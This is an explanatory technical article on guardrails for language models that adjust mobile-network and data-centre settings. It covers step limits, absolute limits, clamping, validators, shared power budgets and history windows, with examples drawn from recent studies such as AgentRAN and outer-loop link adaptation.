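# Guardrails for language models that control networks: step limits, absolute limits and decision history

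## How a language model comes to control a network setting

Mobile networks and data centres have thousands of adjustable numerical settings, such as the power of a transmitter, the signal level at which a phone moves to the next base station, and the share of requests that goes to each server. Engineers or fixed programs normally adjust these settings, but researchers have begun to give some of this work to large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots. The model reads measurements from the network every few seconds or minutes and changes one of the settings. These designs often use three simple guardrails: a limit on the size of each change, a fixed range that the setting must stay within, and a short record of recent decisions included in each new request to the model.

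A cell is the area that one base-station antenna covers. Suppose cell A is using 85% of its radio capacity, while neighbouring cell B is using 40%. Once a minute, a small program collects both figures and sends them to a language model in a prompt that also states the operator's goal, which is to keep the two cells evenly loaded. In this case, the model's answer is to raise B's handover offset by 1 dB, from 4 to 5, and the program writes the new value into the network.

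A handover is a phone's switch from one cell to another, and the offset is a bias that the network adds to the signal comparison that triggers it. Suppose a phone in cell A receives A at −95 dBm and B at −98 dBm (closer to zero is stronger), and B has to lead by more than 1.5 dB before the phone switches. With an offset of 4 dB, B counts as −94 dBm, a lead of only 1 dB, so the phone stays. With 5 dB, B counts as −93 dBm and the phone switches, even though the radio signal is the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoSAware Load Balancing in 5G Cellular Networks* (2025) describes the same mechanism and its main danger, which is that phones near the border switch back and forth between the cells if the offsets change too aggressively. Engineers call this ping-pong.

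A difference of a few decibels can change handover behaviour considerably. *Data-Driven Cellular Mobility Management via Bayesian Optimization and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two reference configurations from 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks, as opposite extremes. In the first, a neighbouring cell must be 3 dB better for 480 ms before the phone is handed over, which limits ping-pong. In the second, the phone can move after 40 ms to a neighbour that is up to 1 dB worse, which avoids failed handovers but causes more ping-pong. The two offsets differ by only 4 dB, though the waiting times also differ a lot.

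The loop has three stages. Measurement collects key performance indicators (KPIs), which are network results such as throughput, error rate, delay or, here, load. Decision turns them into a proposed change. Actuation applies the change. One round of all three is a control cycle, and the number that the model may change, B's offset in this case, is the controlled setting. Ordinary code does the measuring and the actuating, so the model can contribute as little as one number per cycle. Some designs leave out actuation and have the model prepare changes for a human operator, as in *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026). Others are close to the two-cell example. *Agentic Open RAN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses a language model to help adjust a handover offset in steps according to cell load, within a range of −6 to 6 dB.

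### Which layer of the network has time for a model

Most of the experiments take place in Open RAN. The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network between the phones and the operator's core systems, and Open RAN is an architecture that lets third-party software control it through standard interfaces. This software runs in layers, each with its own time budget. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers and their time budgets roughly as follows.

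| Layer | Time for one control cycle | Where the software runs | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-real-time (applications called rApps) | above 1 s | a central controller within the management system | network-wide data, history |
| Near-real-time (xApps) | 10 ms to 1 s | a controller nearer the base stations | recent measurements, policies from the layer above |
| Real-time (dApps) | below 10 ms | on or beside the base station's own processing units | local radio data |

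The real-time layer is still a research proposal. It is meant for decisions that cannot wait for a round trip to an outside controller. According to *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026), that trip can take longer than the time available to decide which phone transmits next.

A loop that runs once a minute fits easily in the non-real-time layer. Giwa, Adewole and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM as a Network Operator*, placed the model in the non-real-time controller because they put inference at hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. Newer measurements are more mixed on whether a language model could work in a faster loop. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales*, had seven models read an operator's request and a table of cell measurements and return a short structured policy. Median times ranged from 0.27 to 2.2 s. The hosted language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash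 met a 1 s limit on 97.5% of calls, GLM-5.3-Flash on 17.9% and Qwen3.8-Flash on none. The network interfaces took under 25 ms, so the model accounted for nearly all of the delay.

A small model on the operator's own hardware can be quick enough. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 met the 1 s limit on essentially every call, but when it had to find the worst-affected of four groups of cells in a 57-cell table, it was right only 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GLM-5.3-Flash was right 97% of the time but usually missed the limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was accurate and usually met the limit, as was Jev-1.13.0, a "decision model" that picks from listed options instead of writing text. Five of the seven models met the limit on at least 97% of calls, so it is no longer generally true that language models are too slow for the near-real-time layer. There are still three reasons not to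 put one there.

That layer allows 1 s at most, and nothing in the test came near 10 ms. The answers were also short, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its minimum. Agents that consult tools along the way take longer. *MX-AI* (Chatzistefanidis, Leone and colleagues, 2025) measured 8.8 s from request to result on a live 5G testbed with GPT-4.1. Queues add to the delay. At two requests a second, with four running in parallel, one in twenty requests to Qwen3.8-Flash waited more than 20 s before the model started. Designers often don't check such delays against the time available. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 139 network decision systems and found 50 that came with a claim to fit some control loop or time budget, but only four of those had measurements to support the claim.

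### A loop running over the air

*AgentRAN* (Elkael, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest published example of such a loop on real radio equipment. The system ran on a private indoor 5G network with three commercial modems. Two represented fixed wireless broadband customers, who have mains power and want speed, and the third represented a battery-powered security camera.

The system used three agents, each a separate set of calls to Claude Sonnet 4 with its own prompt. A manager agent received the operator's goal in plain English and wrote a narrower instruction for each of the other two. A power agent read the KPIs periodically, for example every second, and chose a target signal-to-noise ratio for each modem. A scheduler agent set a maximum throughput for each class of customer. Neither the power agent nor the scheduler agent controlled the radio directly. In every uplink slot, ordinary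 code compared the power agent's target with the actual signal and told the modem to change its power by +1, −1, 0 or +3 dB. The modem's power could therefore change more often than the model updated the target.

The operator gave three goals over one run:

- At the start, the goal was to maximise total throughput without throttling anyone or saving battery. The agents imposed no caps, and the modems shared the capacity evenly at about 20 Mbit/s.
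- At 300 s there was an emergency, and the cameras needed at least 30 Mbit/s. The scheduler agent throttled the broadband modems and the camera's rate rose to between 30 and 40 Mbit/s.
- At 600 s the incident was over. Broadband had priority again, and the camera needed only 5 Mbit/s and had to save battery. The power agent lowered the camera's target, which cut its consumption by about 200 mW compared with the emergency.

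All three guardrails were present. The power agent could change a target by at most 3 dB per cycle and had to keep it between −15 and 18 dB, and each prompt included the last ten KPI samples and a history of decisions. At the 600 s change, the agents lowered the target by the maximum 3 dB for several cycles in a row.

At around 350 s, the scheduler agent began to raise the cap on the broadband modems, apparently to restore some of their speed, but raised it too far. The camera's throughput fell below its 30 Mbit/s minimum. The next KPIs showed the drop, the agent cut the cap sharply, and the camera recovered. Elkael and colleagues present the episode as closed-loop control working as intended, which is fair, but the camera missed its emergency minimum for a while even though every setting was within its permitted range.

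The experiment shows that a loop of this kind can work on real equipment, but not whether the guardrails made the difference, because the team did not run the same scenario with them off. Nor did the team run it with a conventional controller, on the ground that earlier systems cannot accept goals in plain language. The test used three modems in one room. The published curves come from one run, though the team checked that KPIs and instructions were consistent over ten.

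### What the model is good for, and its faults as a controller

Operators have two reasons to want a language model to control a network setting. First, it accepts an *intent*, which *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) defines as a statement of the desired outcome rather than of the configuration steps. AgentRAN's manager agent, for example, wrote instructions for both power and scheduling from one sentence that declared a life emergency and gave the cameras high priority and at least 30 Mbit/s. Second, it needs no training for the particular site. A conventional machine-learning controller needs data from the network before it can start, and usually needs retraining when the goal changes. With a language model, Elkael and colleagues changed the goal twice in ten minutes by typing a new sentence each time.

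Neither reason requires the model to choose the number in every cycle, and there is some evidence that it shouldn't. In the same study that timed the seven models, Li and colleagues had each model set traffic priorities directly, once a second, in a simulated network of 21 cells. They compared this with leaving the per-second adjustment to a simple numerical program that followed a policy. In 28 comparisons, direct control never clearly reduced missed service targets and clearly increased them five times, although average throughput was somewhat higher. The analysis was exploratory and covered only one simulated scenario, but it agrees with the division of labour in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026), where language models interpret and propose, and any action that needs a stability or safety guarantee is left to mechanisms that engineers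 can bound and check.

A designer who does put the model in the loop has to expect faults that a formula doesn't have.

A language model can give different answers to the same input, even when the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, is set to zero. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists the causes in commercial services: the provider batches requests together, updates the model without notice, or changes the low-level code that runs it. With identical loads in two successive minutes, the two-cell loop might get +1 dB and then +2 dB.

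The number can be wrong but look normal. Li and colleagues made the language models reply in a fixed format. With clean data, every reply at the largest table size was valid, and the mistakes came from misreading the table. Contradictory rows made these mistakes much more common, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from 96% to 67% correct. In the two-cell example, a model that mistakes A for the idle cell raises A's offset and sends more phones to the crowded cell, and a format check won't detect the error.

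Malformed output is the rarer problem now that servers can enforce a format, but it still happens. On the largest contradictory tables, GLM-5.3-Flash failed to return a valid policy in 8% of cases. To catch malformed output, Giwa and colleagues put a validator between the model and the network to check the units and bounds of every command before it goes out.

A model can also reply too late. In *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, Chauhan and Pendyala (2026) had models steer web traffic between servers on a 10 s cycle. One model, at its highest reasoning effort, completed a median of 27.5 of its 60 scheduled decisions.

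### The three guardrails and the basic rule

The **step limit**, written *d*, is the largest change to the controlled setting that one control cycle allows. The **absolute limits** are a fixed minimum and maximum that the setting may never pass. Code enforces both by clamping, which means replacing an out-of-range value by the nearest permitted one: clamp(*x*, low, high) is *x* itself if *x* lies between low and high, and otherwise whichever end is nearer. The two limits combine into one line:

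> new setting = clamp(old setting + clamp(proposed change, −*d*, +*d*), minimum, maximum)

Cell B's offset is now 5 dB, with a step limit of 1.5 dB and a maximum of 6 dB. The model proposes a change of +4 dB. The inner clamp applies the step limit and cuts the change to +1.5 dB, which would bring the offset to 6.5 dB. The outer clamp applies the maximum and cuts the offset to 6 dB, which the program writes into the network. Each time a limit alters a proposal, it counts as a guardrail firing and is worth logging, because the log shows what the model would have done on its own. If the model returns a target value instead of a change, the program first subtracts the old setting, so a reply of "9 dB" becomes the same +4 dB.

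In that cycle, the absolute limit alone would have given the same result, since 5 + 4 = 9 is also clamped to 6. The step limit matters more in the middle of the range. Starting from 0 dB, the same proposal of +4 stays within the absolute limit, so without a step limit it would move the border between the cells by 4 dB in one minute. The step limit reduces that move to 1.5 dB, and would do the same if a misplaced decimal point turned +4 into +40.

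Elkael and colleagues describe AgentRAN's limits as part of each agent's prompt, and they do not describe separate code that enforces them. A language model usually respects a bound in its prompt, but the clamp enforces the bound even when the model ignores it, and takes one line of code. The clamp needs a number to work on, so the system also needs a fallback for when the model's reply is missing or unreadable. The simplest is to keep the old setting.

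The **history window** is a record of the last few decisions and their measured results, which the program adds to each new request to the model. An entry for cell B might read "offset from 4 to 5 dB, load of A from 85% to 79%, load of B from 40% to 46%". Without the window, the request contains only the present loads, and nothing in it shows that the model raised the offset a minute ago or that the phones are still moving. The window can help the model propose a better setting, but it doesn't restrict what the model may propose, so the two limits still apply to the answer.

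## Choosing what the model may change and fixing its absolute limits

In the two-cell example, the model's number goes straight into the network. A designer can instead pass that number to a conventional algorithm that sets the physical quantity, as AgentRAN does with the modems' power. The designer must make this choice before setting any limits, because it determines which number the limits apply to.

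### Letting the model steer an algorithm

Wadayama (2026), in *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels*, simulated a transmitter that divides a power budget of 40 units among eight parallel radio channels, some much better than others. A numerical optimiser adjusts each channel's power, in steps that take milliseconds, to raise a weighted sum of the channels' data rates. On a slower cycle, typically one to three seconds, a language model reads a summary of the channels' current state, without any history, and a plain-English instruction such as "Prioritize channels 7 and 8". It returns eight weights, which determine how much each channel's rate counts in the sum, and can also return a new power budget, but only the optimiser sets the power of each channel.

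After every nudge, the optimiser checks the total. Wadayama works with amplitudes, written λ, and a channel's power is the square of its amplitude. If the powers add up to more than the budget *P*, the optimiser shrinks all the amplitudes by the same factor:

> new λᵢ = λᵢ × √*P* / √(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₈²)

This operation is a projection, meaning it moves a point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. A clamp does the same for a single number. For example, three channels with amplitudes of 6, 4 and 2 have powers of 36, 16 and 4, which add up to 56. With a budget of 40, the projection multiplies each amplitude by √40/√56, or about 0.845. The powers become 25.7, 11.4 and 2.9, which add up to 40.

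The total therefore stays within the budget whatever weights the model returns. Wadayama counts this as the first of five layers of guardrails:

1. **Indirect control.** The model sets only the weights and the budget, and the projection enforces the budget.
2. **Normalisation and clamping.** Code replaces negative weights by zero, rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and falls back on equal weights if all of them are zero. It also clamps the budget to a fixed range.
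3. **Smoothing.** The value that takes effect is an average of the old value and the model's proposal, half each in the experiments.
4. **Fallback.** If the model's reply fails, the current weights and budget stay in force.
5. **Explanation.** The model gives a reason for each decision, which an operator can read. This layer doesn't stop anything by itself.

Suppose three channels have equal weights and the total budget is 40, within a permitted range of 10 to 40. The model returns weights of 5, −1 and 0 and a budget of 4,000. Code changes the weights to 1, 0 and 0 and the budget to 40. Smoothing then gives weights of 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. This one absurd reply therefore changes the weights but leaves the budget at 40.

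The projection only keeps the total within budget. One of Wadayama's test instructions was to shut down the three weakest channels. The model set their weights to zero, and their data rates fell almost to zero. If a model did the same by mistake, the total would still be within budget and no layer would prevent it. An operator who needs a minimum rate on every channel has to add that to the optimiser as a second constraint.

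The model followed instructions within those bounds. When told to use as little power as possible while keeping the total rate above 10 bits, it cut the budget from 40 to about 18, and the rate settled near 10. In another run, Wadayama told the model to equalise the channels and swapped the strong and weak ones halfway through. The final gap between the best and worst channel was 0.22 bits with the model and 0.55 with fixed equal weights. That comparison is somewhat biased towards the model, because the optimiser with equal weights was maximising the total rate, not trying to equalise the channels. A short formula that favours weak channels might have done as well.

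*Advanced AI Service Provisioning in O-RAN through LLM Engine Integration* (2026) describes another system with indirect control, which its developers chose after trying the alternative. At first, the language model had to recognise congestion from raw measurements, but it was too slow, gave different answers to identical inputs and sometimes reported congestion that did not exist. In the final design, the model only fills in the blanks of control programs that engineers have already tested, and each blank has a predefined set of values. The paper gives no error rates, but other studies have found the same faults.

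The distinction between direct and indirect control is not sharp, because a handover offset is already an input to the base station's handover algorithm. How tightly a setting must be limited depends on whether the algorithm that uses it enforces the constraint the operator cares about. Wadayama's optimiser enforces a power budget, but the handover algorithm does nothing to keep a cell from overloading, so cell B's offset needs tight limits of its own.

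### Where to enforce a limit

The easiest place to put a limit is the prompt. An example from outside network control is *Evolving LLM-Derived Control Policies for Residential EV Charging* (Purnananda, Wruck and Guo, 2026), which covers a home charger that can also sell a car battery's energy back to the grid. In the paper's main method, GPT-4o writes a short Python function that chooses the charging power every five minutes. A simulator runs the function, and the model revises it based on the results. The prompt includes the charger's limits of ±7 kW and a rule against taking the battery below 20% charge.

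Purnananda and colleagues call these limits "Hard Constraints", but the model wrote a function that broke one. Their sample of the feedback to the model includes "Discharged battery below 20% SoC limit" (SoC is the state of charge), and the next prompt asked for a correction. Such an error does no harm in a simulator, and an engineer can read the finished function, about 15 lines long, before installing it. When a model answers afresh every minute on a live network, an engineer has no chance to review each answer before it takes effect.

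*PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model breaks rules of this kind, again outside networks. The system uses Gemini-2.5-Flash to adjust 18 Android phone settings, such as screen brightness and location accuracy, to save battery. The prompt contains the valid ranges and rules such as keeping precise location on during navigation. Adding a separate check reduced the share of the model's actions that broke a rule from 17.0% to 0.59%.

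The 17% doesn't predict the result for a handover offset, because many of the phone rules depend on what the user is doing, which is harder than staying inside a numerical range. Newer models may also do better. Feng and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.59% to combinations of settings that their rules don't cover, but the check is itself a call to the language model and can also make mistakes. For plain ranges, these errors are avoidable because ordinary code can verify every time that, for example, brightness is between 0 and 4,096.

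Stating the limits in the prompt is still useful. Chauhan and Pendyala instruct their web-traffic model to halve the weight of a server that keeps failing, but never to set it below 1, and to use a separate "drain" command to remove a server completely. A clamp in code would also keep the weight from falling below 1, but the clamped result alone would not show the model that "drain" is the better command for removing a server.

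A designer who can modify the model itself can also build the limit into its output. De Silva, Pokhrel and Kua (2026), in *Small Language Model-based Control for BBR over Low Earth Orbit Satellite Internet*, did this for BBR, Google's method for deciding how fast a computer sends data over the internet. BBR estimates the capacity of the slowest link on the path and multiplies the estimate by a pacing gain. The gain is 1.25 when BBR probes for more capacity, 0.9 when it drains the queue that probing leaves behind, and 1 the rest of the time. Over Starlink's satellite links, BBR was faster than three rival methods but had to resend far more packets. De Silva and colleagues therefore trained small language models to choose among eleven gains from 0.90 to 1.25. The model's last layer produces a score for each of the eleven gains instead of text, so the model cannot produce a gain of 12.5 or an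 unreadable reply.

Restricting the model to eleven gains leaves two gaps. First, the model can pick a gain that is wrong for BBR's current phase. In the training examples, only gains above 1 count as correct while BBR is probing and only gains below 1 while it is draining, but the output layer allows all eleven at any time, so a model that picks 1.25 while BBR is draining breaks no limit. Second, the model controls the sending rate indirectly, through a gain that multiplies BBR's bandwidth estimate, so limiting the gain limits the rate only if the estimate is sound. If a link carries 100 Mbit/s and BBR estimates this correctly, the eleven gains allow between 90 and 125 Mbit/s. If BBR wrongly estimates 200 Mbit/s, the same gains allow between 180 and 250 Mbit/s, all far too fast for the link.

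The study's results should also be treated with caution, because De Silva and colleagues tested the models on recorded traffic to Tokyo and estimated the outcome with formulas. In these formulas, every gain of 1 or more gives the same throughput, but higher gains lead to more resent packets, so cautious gains have a built-in advantage. The useful finding for other designs is that a decision took less than 5 ms. Most commercial services don't let customers replace a model's last layer, but a reply format that lists the permitted values has much the same effect.

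Code that checks the model's output is the most general solution because it works with any model. In *An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents* (Triolo, Valcarenghi and Paolini, 2026), a model chooses which traffic-control components a 5G base station runs and sets their parameters. One component is CoDel, a queue that drops packets when their waiting time stays above a target. A validator checks the format of the model's answer, discards any component that is not on a list of permitted ones, and then clamps every number to an allowed range, such as 5 to 100 ms for the CoDel target. If the result is not a usable configuration, the validator installs a default. On an emulated radio link, the system met all the operator's requirements 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a fixed configuration. The fixed configuration could not follow changes in the requirements, so the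 difference measures the value of adapting, not the value of the validator.

A clamp can also turn an obvious mistake into a plausible value. Suppose the model's reply gives a CoDel target of 20 ms in microseconds, as 20,000, but the code reads it as milliseconds. The clamp reduces this to 100 ms, the maximum and five times the intended value. Rejecting the reply and keeping the old target would be better. One workable rule is to clamp values a little outside the range and reject those far outside it, for example more than twice the maximum. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) goes further by rejecting the whole proposal whenever a model's division of network capacity exceeds a resource ceiling or breaks a guaranteed service minimum. Its code then substitutes a conservative default and logs the event.

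The final check belongs at the last point before the network, even if the limits also appear elsewhere. A check there also catches bad values from other sources, such as an old stored policy or an operator's typing error. In *Agentic Open RAN*, Li and colleagues check the hard limits when the slower layer publishes a policy and again in the faster layer on every one-second cycle.

### Finding the minimum and maximum

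The widest possible range is the one the equipment accepts. Feng and colleagues' system reads this range from the phone at set-up, so an engineer doesn't have to copy it by hand. But equipment usually accepts a far wider range than is sensible. For example, the 3GPP standard allows handover offsets from −24 to 24 dB, while Li and colleagues allow −6 to 6 dB.

For radio power, the legal limit is often lower than the hardware limit. A spectrum licence commonly caps the radiated power, which includes the focusing effect of the antenna, but the model controls the power at the transmitter. Suppose the licence allows 60 dBm, the antenna adds 17 dB and the cable loses 1 dB. The transmitter may then put out at most 60 − 17 + 1 = 44 dBm, or about 25 W. If the transmitter is rated at 46 dBm (40 W) and an engineer enters that rating as the maximum, the model can exceed the licensed power. If a technician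 later fits an antenna with 19 dB of gain, the correct maximum drops to 42 dBm, even though the control software hasn't changed.

An operator may want an even lower cap. Wadayama's power budget, for example, is how much power the operator is willing to use given battery charge, heat and interference, and it can change during operation.

An operator can narrow the range further by listing the values that a setting took over the past year, leaving out the periods in which the KPIs were poor, and using the span of what remains. That span may be too narrow if the record contains only good conditions. Triolo and colleagues cut the capacity of their radio link from about 24 to 11.5 Mbit/s in the middle of a run. The model responded by capping the background traffic at about 11 Mbit/s, which left room for the delay-sensitive traffic, and the system met its requirements about 88% of the time, compared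 with about 40% for the fixed configuration. If an operator had set a minimum of 15 Mbit/s for that cap because nobody had ever used a lower value, the clamp would have raised the cap from 11 to 15 Mbit/s, more than the link could carry, and caused the congestion that the model's cap was meant to prevent.

Zero is often a bad choice for the minimum. Wadayama keeps every amplitude at 0.1 or above because the optimiser uses the slope of the data rate, which is zero when the amplitude is zero. A channel that lost all its power would therefore never get any back. Web servers have a similar problem. A server with a weight of 0 receives no new requests, so its error rate can't be used to tell whether it has recovered. A small positive minimum keeps some requests going to the server so that its error rate can still be measured.

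### Settings that share a total

Suppose four cells at one site share a power supply that can deliver 100 units, and each cell may use between 10 and 40. If the model outputs 40 for every cell, each value passes its own check, but the site would draw 160. Separate ranges cannot prevent this unless the maximums add up to 100 or less. The operator could lower them to 25 each, which is safe without further code. But then a crowded cell can never have more than 25, even when the other three need only 10 each and the supply has 45 units to spare.

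The alternative is to keep the wide ranges and also check the sum. Wadayama's projection does this for power by shrinking all the amplitudes by the same factor, which multiplies each power by the budget divided by the total. With a budget of 100, four requests for 40 become 40 × 100/160 = 25 each. If the model asks for 40, 40, 20 and 10, a total of 110, they become 36.4, 36.4, 18.2 and 9.1.

The last of these is below the cell's minimum of 10. Wadayama's design has the same flaw in principle, since the projection runs after the step that enforces the lower limit. It hardly matters there, because the eight minimums together come to only 0.08 units out of a budget of 40. In the four cells, the minimums take up 40 of the 100 units, so the code should scale down only the part of each request that lies above the minimum:

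> setting = minimum + (request − minimum) × (shared limit − sum of minimums) / (sum of requests − sum of minimums)

Here the fraction is (100 − 40)/(110 − 40), or 6/7. The settings are then 35.7, 35.7, 18.6 and 10, which add up to 100 and stay within each cell's range. The code first clamps each request to its cell's range, then applies the formula only if the total exceeds the shared limit. It must not start if the minimums alone add up to more than the shared limit, because no valid setting would exist.

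The order in which the program writes the new values matters too. Suppose the cells go from 40, 20, 20 and 20 to 20, 40, 20 and 20. Both sets add up to 100, but if the program raises the second cell before it lowers the first, the site briefly draws 120. The program should write the reductions first and wait for the equipment to confirm them before it writes the increases.

A shared limit can also conflict with the step limit. If the power supply partly fails and can deliver only 60 units, four cells at 25 each have to come down to 15. A step limit of 2 units per cycle would spread that reduction over five cycles, with the supply overloaded in the meantime. The designer has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority, and if the shared limit protects equipment, it should override the step limit.

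### Why a step limit needs an absolute limit

A model that keeps moving a setting in the same direction can move it any distance in small steps. *Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from outside networking whose arithmetic is easy to follow. The system tunes how the online marketplace Shopee ranks products. In each round, a search program scores 5,000 combinations of ranking parameters. The score rises with a measure of sales and falls by a penalty if the combination harms something else, such as advertising. The penalty is a weight multiplied by the square of the harm. A language model adjusts each weight by multiplying it by a factor, and code keeps that factor between 0.5 and 2.0 per round, whatever the model proposes.

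Suppose a weight starts at 1,000 and the model doubles it every round, which the step limit allows. After six rounds the weight is 64,000, and a seventh doubling would take it to 128,000. An absolute limit that keeps every weight between, for example, 1,000 and 80,000 stops it at 80,000. The weight has then crossed the whole range in seven rounds, or about 28 hours at four hours a round. Without the absolute limit, 20 rounds of doubling would have multiplied it by more than a million.

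A weight can cross the range faster than that, because the step limit covers only the model's own changes. A separate rule in the same system raises a weight by 28% whenever the system has broken the corresponding constraint in a round. If the model and the rule both raise the weight in the same round, it grows by a factor of up to 2.57, and five such rounds are enough to cross the range. When two programs change the same number, a step limit has to apply to their combined change.

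The range is also very wide. At a weight of 1,000, 1% harm cancels a 1% rise in the sales measure, while at 80,000 it cancels an 80% rise. The search program would often accept 1% harm at the lower weight but almost never at the higher one, so the system can behave very differently within the permitted range. Absolute limits keep the weight from changing without bound, but a designer who wants consistent behaviour has to choose them by their effects rather than by picking round numbers.

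The model in this system also adjusts a second number, a correction to the forecast of how well test results will carry over to live sales. The correction can change by at most 0.1 per round. This cap protects against a single error by the model, which is the reason Cheng and colleagues give for it. But none of their seven safety layers sets a minimum or maximum for the accumulated correction, so ten errors in the same direction can add up to 1.0. A separate learning rule keeps pulling the forecast back towards the measured results, which makes such drift less likely but doesn't limit it.

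The same calculation works for any setting with a fixed step. If cell B's offset may range from −6 to 6 dB in steps of 1.5 dB, a model that keeps moving it in the wrong direction takes eight cycles, or eight minutes, to go from one end to the other. The operator therefore has to find both ends of the range acceptable, since a run of bad decisions can reach either one before anyone checks.

### Who may move a limit

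Limits need to be adjustable because fixed ones soon become wrong, but they give no protection if the model can change them at will. In *From Intents to Actions*, Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026) let a language model help adjust such a limit. Working at Ericsson, they simulated a 5G network whose operator wants the highest total throughput and at least 7 Mbit/s for streaming users "whenever possible". Users with a poor signal sometimes cannot get 7 Mbit/s, and trying to give it to them uses up capacity that would serve others better.

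When too many recent measurements fall short of the requirement, a small language model receives a summary of them and selects one of three outputs: increase, decrease or no change. It never proposes an amount. Ordinary code, called the adaptor, calculates the amount from the gap between the requirement and the measured average. The adaptor then limits the result to a maximum per update, a budget for the current episode, and a fixed floor and ceiling, and it enforces a cooldown before the next update. In the published example, the requirement was 7.00 Mbit/s, the average was 6.92 Mbit/s, and 60% of the measurements in the window had fallen short. The model output "decrease", and the adaptor lowered the requirement by 0.08 to 6.92 Mbit/s. In the simulation, the cell's total throughput rose by 4.79% after these adjustments began.

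As printed, the adaptor's formula limits each change to both the distance from the floor and the distance from the ceiling, whichever way the requirement is moving. A requirement that starts at its ceiling can therefore never decrease, because its distance from the ceiling is zero. Anyone who copies the adaptor should change the formula to use only the distance to the bound the requirement is moving toward.

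The floor matters more than the other restrictions because only the floor limits how far the requirement can fall over many episodes. The budget resets with each new episode of poor measurements, so a long series of episodes can lower the requirement repeatedly. In the example, the new requirement equals the measured average. If the service keeps getting worse, the requirement can follow it down, and the reports will look better than the service is. The requirement is also a promise to users, so relaxing it is more serious than changing an offset or a weight. The operator permitted this with the phrase "whenever possible", and the adaptor did not change the requirements on error rate and delay.

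Li and colleagues separate movable limits from fixed ones more systematically, by listing who may set each field in a policy. Their language model may choose a handover-offset step between 0.5 and 1.5 dB. Every 30 to 60 seconds, a tuning component can adjust that step and several waiting times based on recent results. Each adjustment has its own maximum size and cooldown, and can have an expiry time after which the old value returns. The tuner can never change the outer ranges, the minimum waiting times or the overall budgets. The platform sets the limit on uplink interference without involving the model.

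A design like this has an inner limit that software can move within a fixed outer limit. An engineer checking whether the loop is safe has to use the outer limit. If the offset step is currently 0.8 dB but the model may raise it to 1.5 dB, the engineer has to calculate the worst case with 1.5 dB.

Tightening a limit automatically is easier to defend than loosening it. *Agentic AI-RAN* uses a simulated copy of the network to help choose actions. When the copy and the real network drift too far apart, the controller automatically takes smaller steps and tightens its thresholds. A person should decide whether to loosen an outer limit. The Net Analyzer design already requires an operator to approve every configuration change, and the same procedure suits a change of limits, with the values kept in a file that the model's program can read but not write.

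## Choosing the largest change allowed per cycle

Since the 3G era, mobile networks have used a loop called outer-loop link adaptation (OLLA) to correct one number in fixed steps. OLLA uses no language model, but there are good measurements of how its step size affects a network, and the trade-off in choosing that size applies to any loop with a step limit.

### Step size in link adaptation

A base station has to decide how densely to pack data into each block it sends to a phone. Dense packing carries more data but needs a better signal. If the signal is too weak, the phone can't decode the block and the base station has to send it again. Phones report their signal quality, but the reports are coarse and often late, so OLLA adds a correction in dB. Each time a block arrives, OLLA raises the correction a little, which makes the next block slightly denser. Each time a block fails, OLLA lowers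 the correction by a larger amount. Wiesmayr, Maggi and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, give the formula that connects the two steps:

> step up = step down × target error rate / (1 − target error rate)

With the usual target of 10% failed blocks and a step down of 1 dB, the step up is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11 dB. Nine successes then raise the correction by as much as one failure lowers it, so the correction stops drifting when one block in ten fails. For any pair of steps, the error rate settles at the step up divided by the sum of both steps. *LOLLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses default steps of 0.1 dB up and 1 dB down, which gives an error rate of 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%.

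The formula sets the ratio of the steps but not their size. Suppose the signal suddenly improves by 10 dB. At 0.11 dB per success, the correction needs about 90 blocks to catch up, and until then the base station sends less data than it could. With steps twice as large, it needs only about 45. But larger steps also cause larger swings once the signal is stable, because the correction keeps climbing until a block fails and then drops by the full step down.

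Wiesmayr and colleagues tested this over the air with a phone and a base-station radio in a shielded chamber, where a rotating panel blocked the path between them and cleared it again every 8 seconds. They compared steps down of 0.5, 1 and 2 dB, and none was best throughout. When the phone received 1 Mbit/s, all three gave similar throughput, but the 0.5 dB step failed to hold the error rate near its target. At about 100 Mbit/s, the 0.5 dB step was best and scored roughly 14% higher than the 1 dB step on a measure that combines speed and efficiency, while the 2 dB step was worst.

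The panel turned at the same speed in every test, but the amount of feedback differed. At 1 Mbit/s the base station sends few blocks, so it makes few corrections while the panel turns, and each one has to be larger. The right step size therefore depends on how much conditions change between corrections. A designer who changes the length of the control cycle has to recalculate the step limit.

If conditions change very fast, a fixed step may not keep up. Wang and colleagues simulated phones moving at different speeds and compared OLLA with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which can choose any correction. At walking pace, the two had throughput within 3% of each other. At about 60 km/h, the trained controller had 92% more.

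The trained controller had much better information than OLLA, so its higher throughput is not by itself a reason to remove step limits. At about 30 km/h, OLLA reached 171 Mbit/s and the trained controller reached 254. When Wang and colleagues restricted the trained controller to its own recent choices and whether they succeeded, it reached only 185. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra measurements, and a designer whose loop falls behind should check what the loop measures before raising the limit.

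Unlike OLLA, a language model can propose less than the full step. But when the setting is far from where it should be, the limit cuts every proposal to the same size, and the loop moves in fixed steps as OLLA does. AgentRAN's power target fell this way when the operator's goal changed.

### Working out a limit

Two sums give a range for the step limit:

> cycles needed = distance / step limit
>
> greatest movement in a period = step limit × cycles in the period

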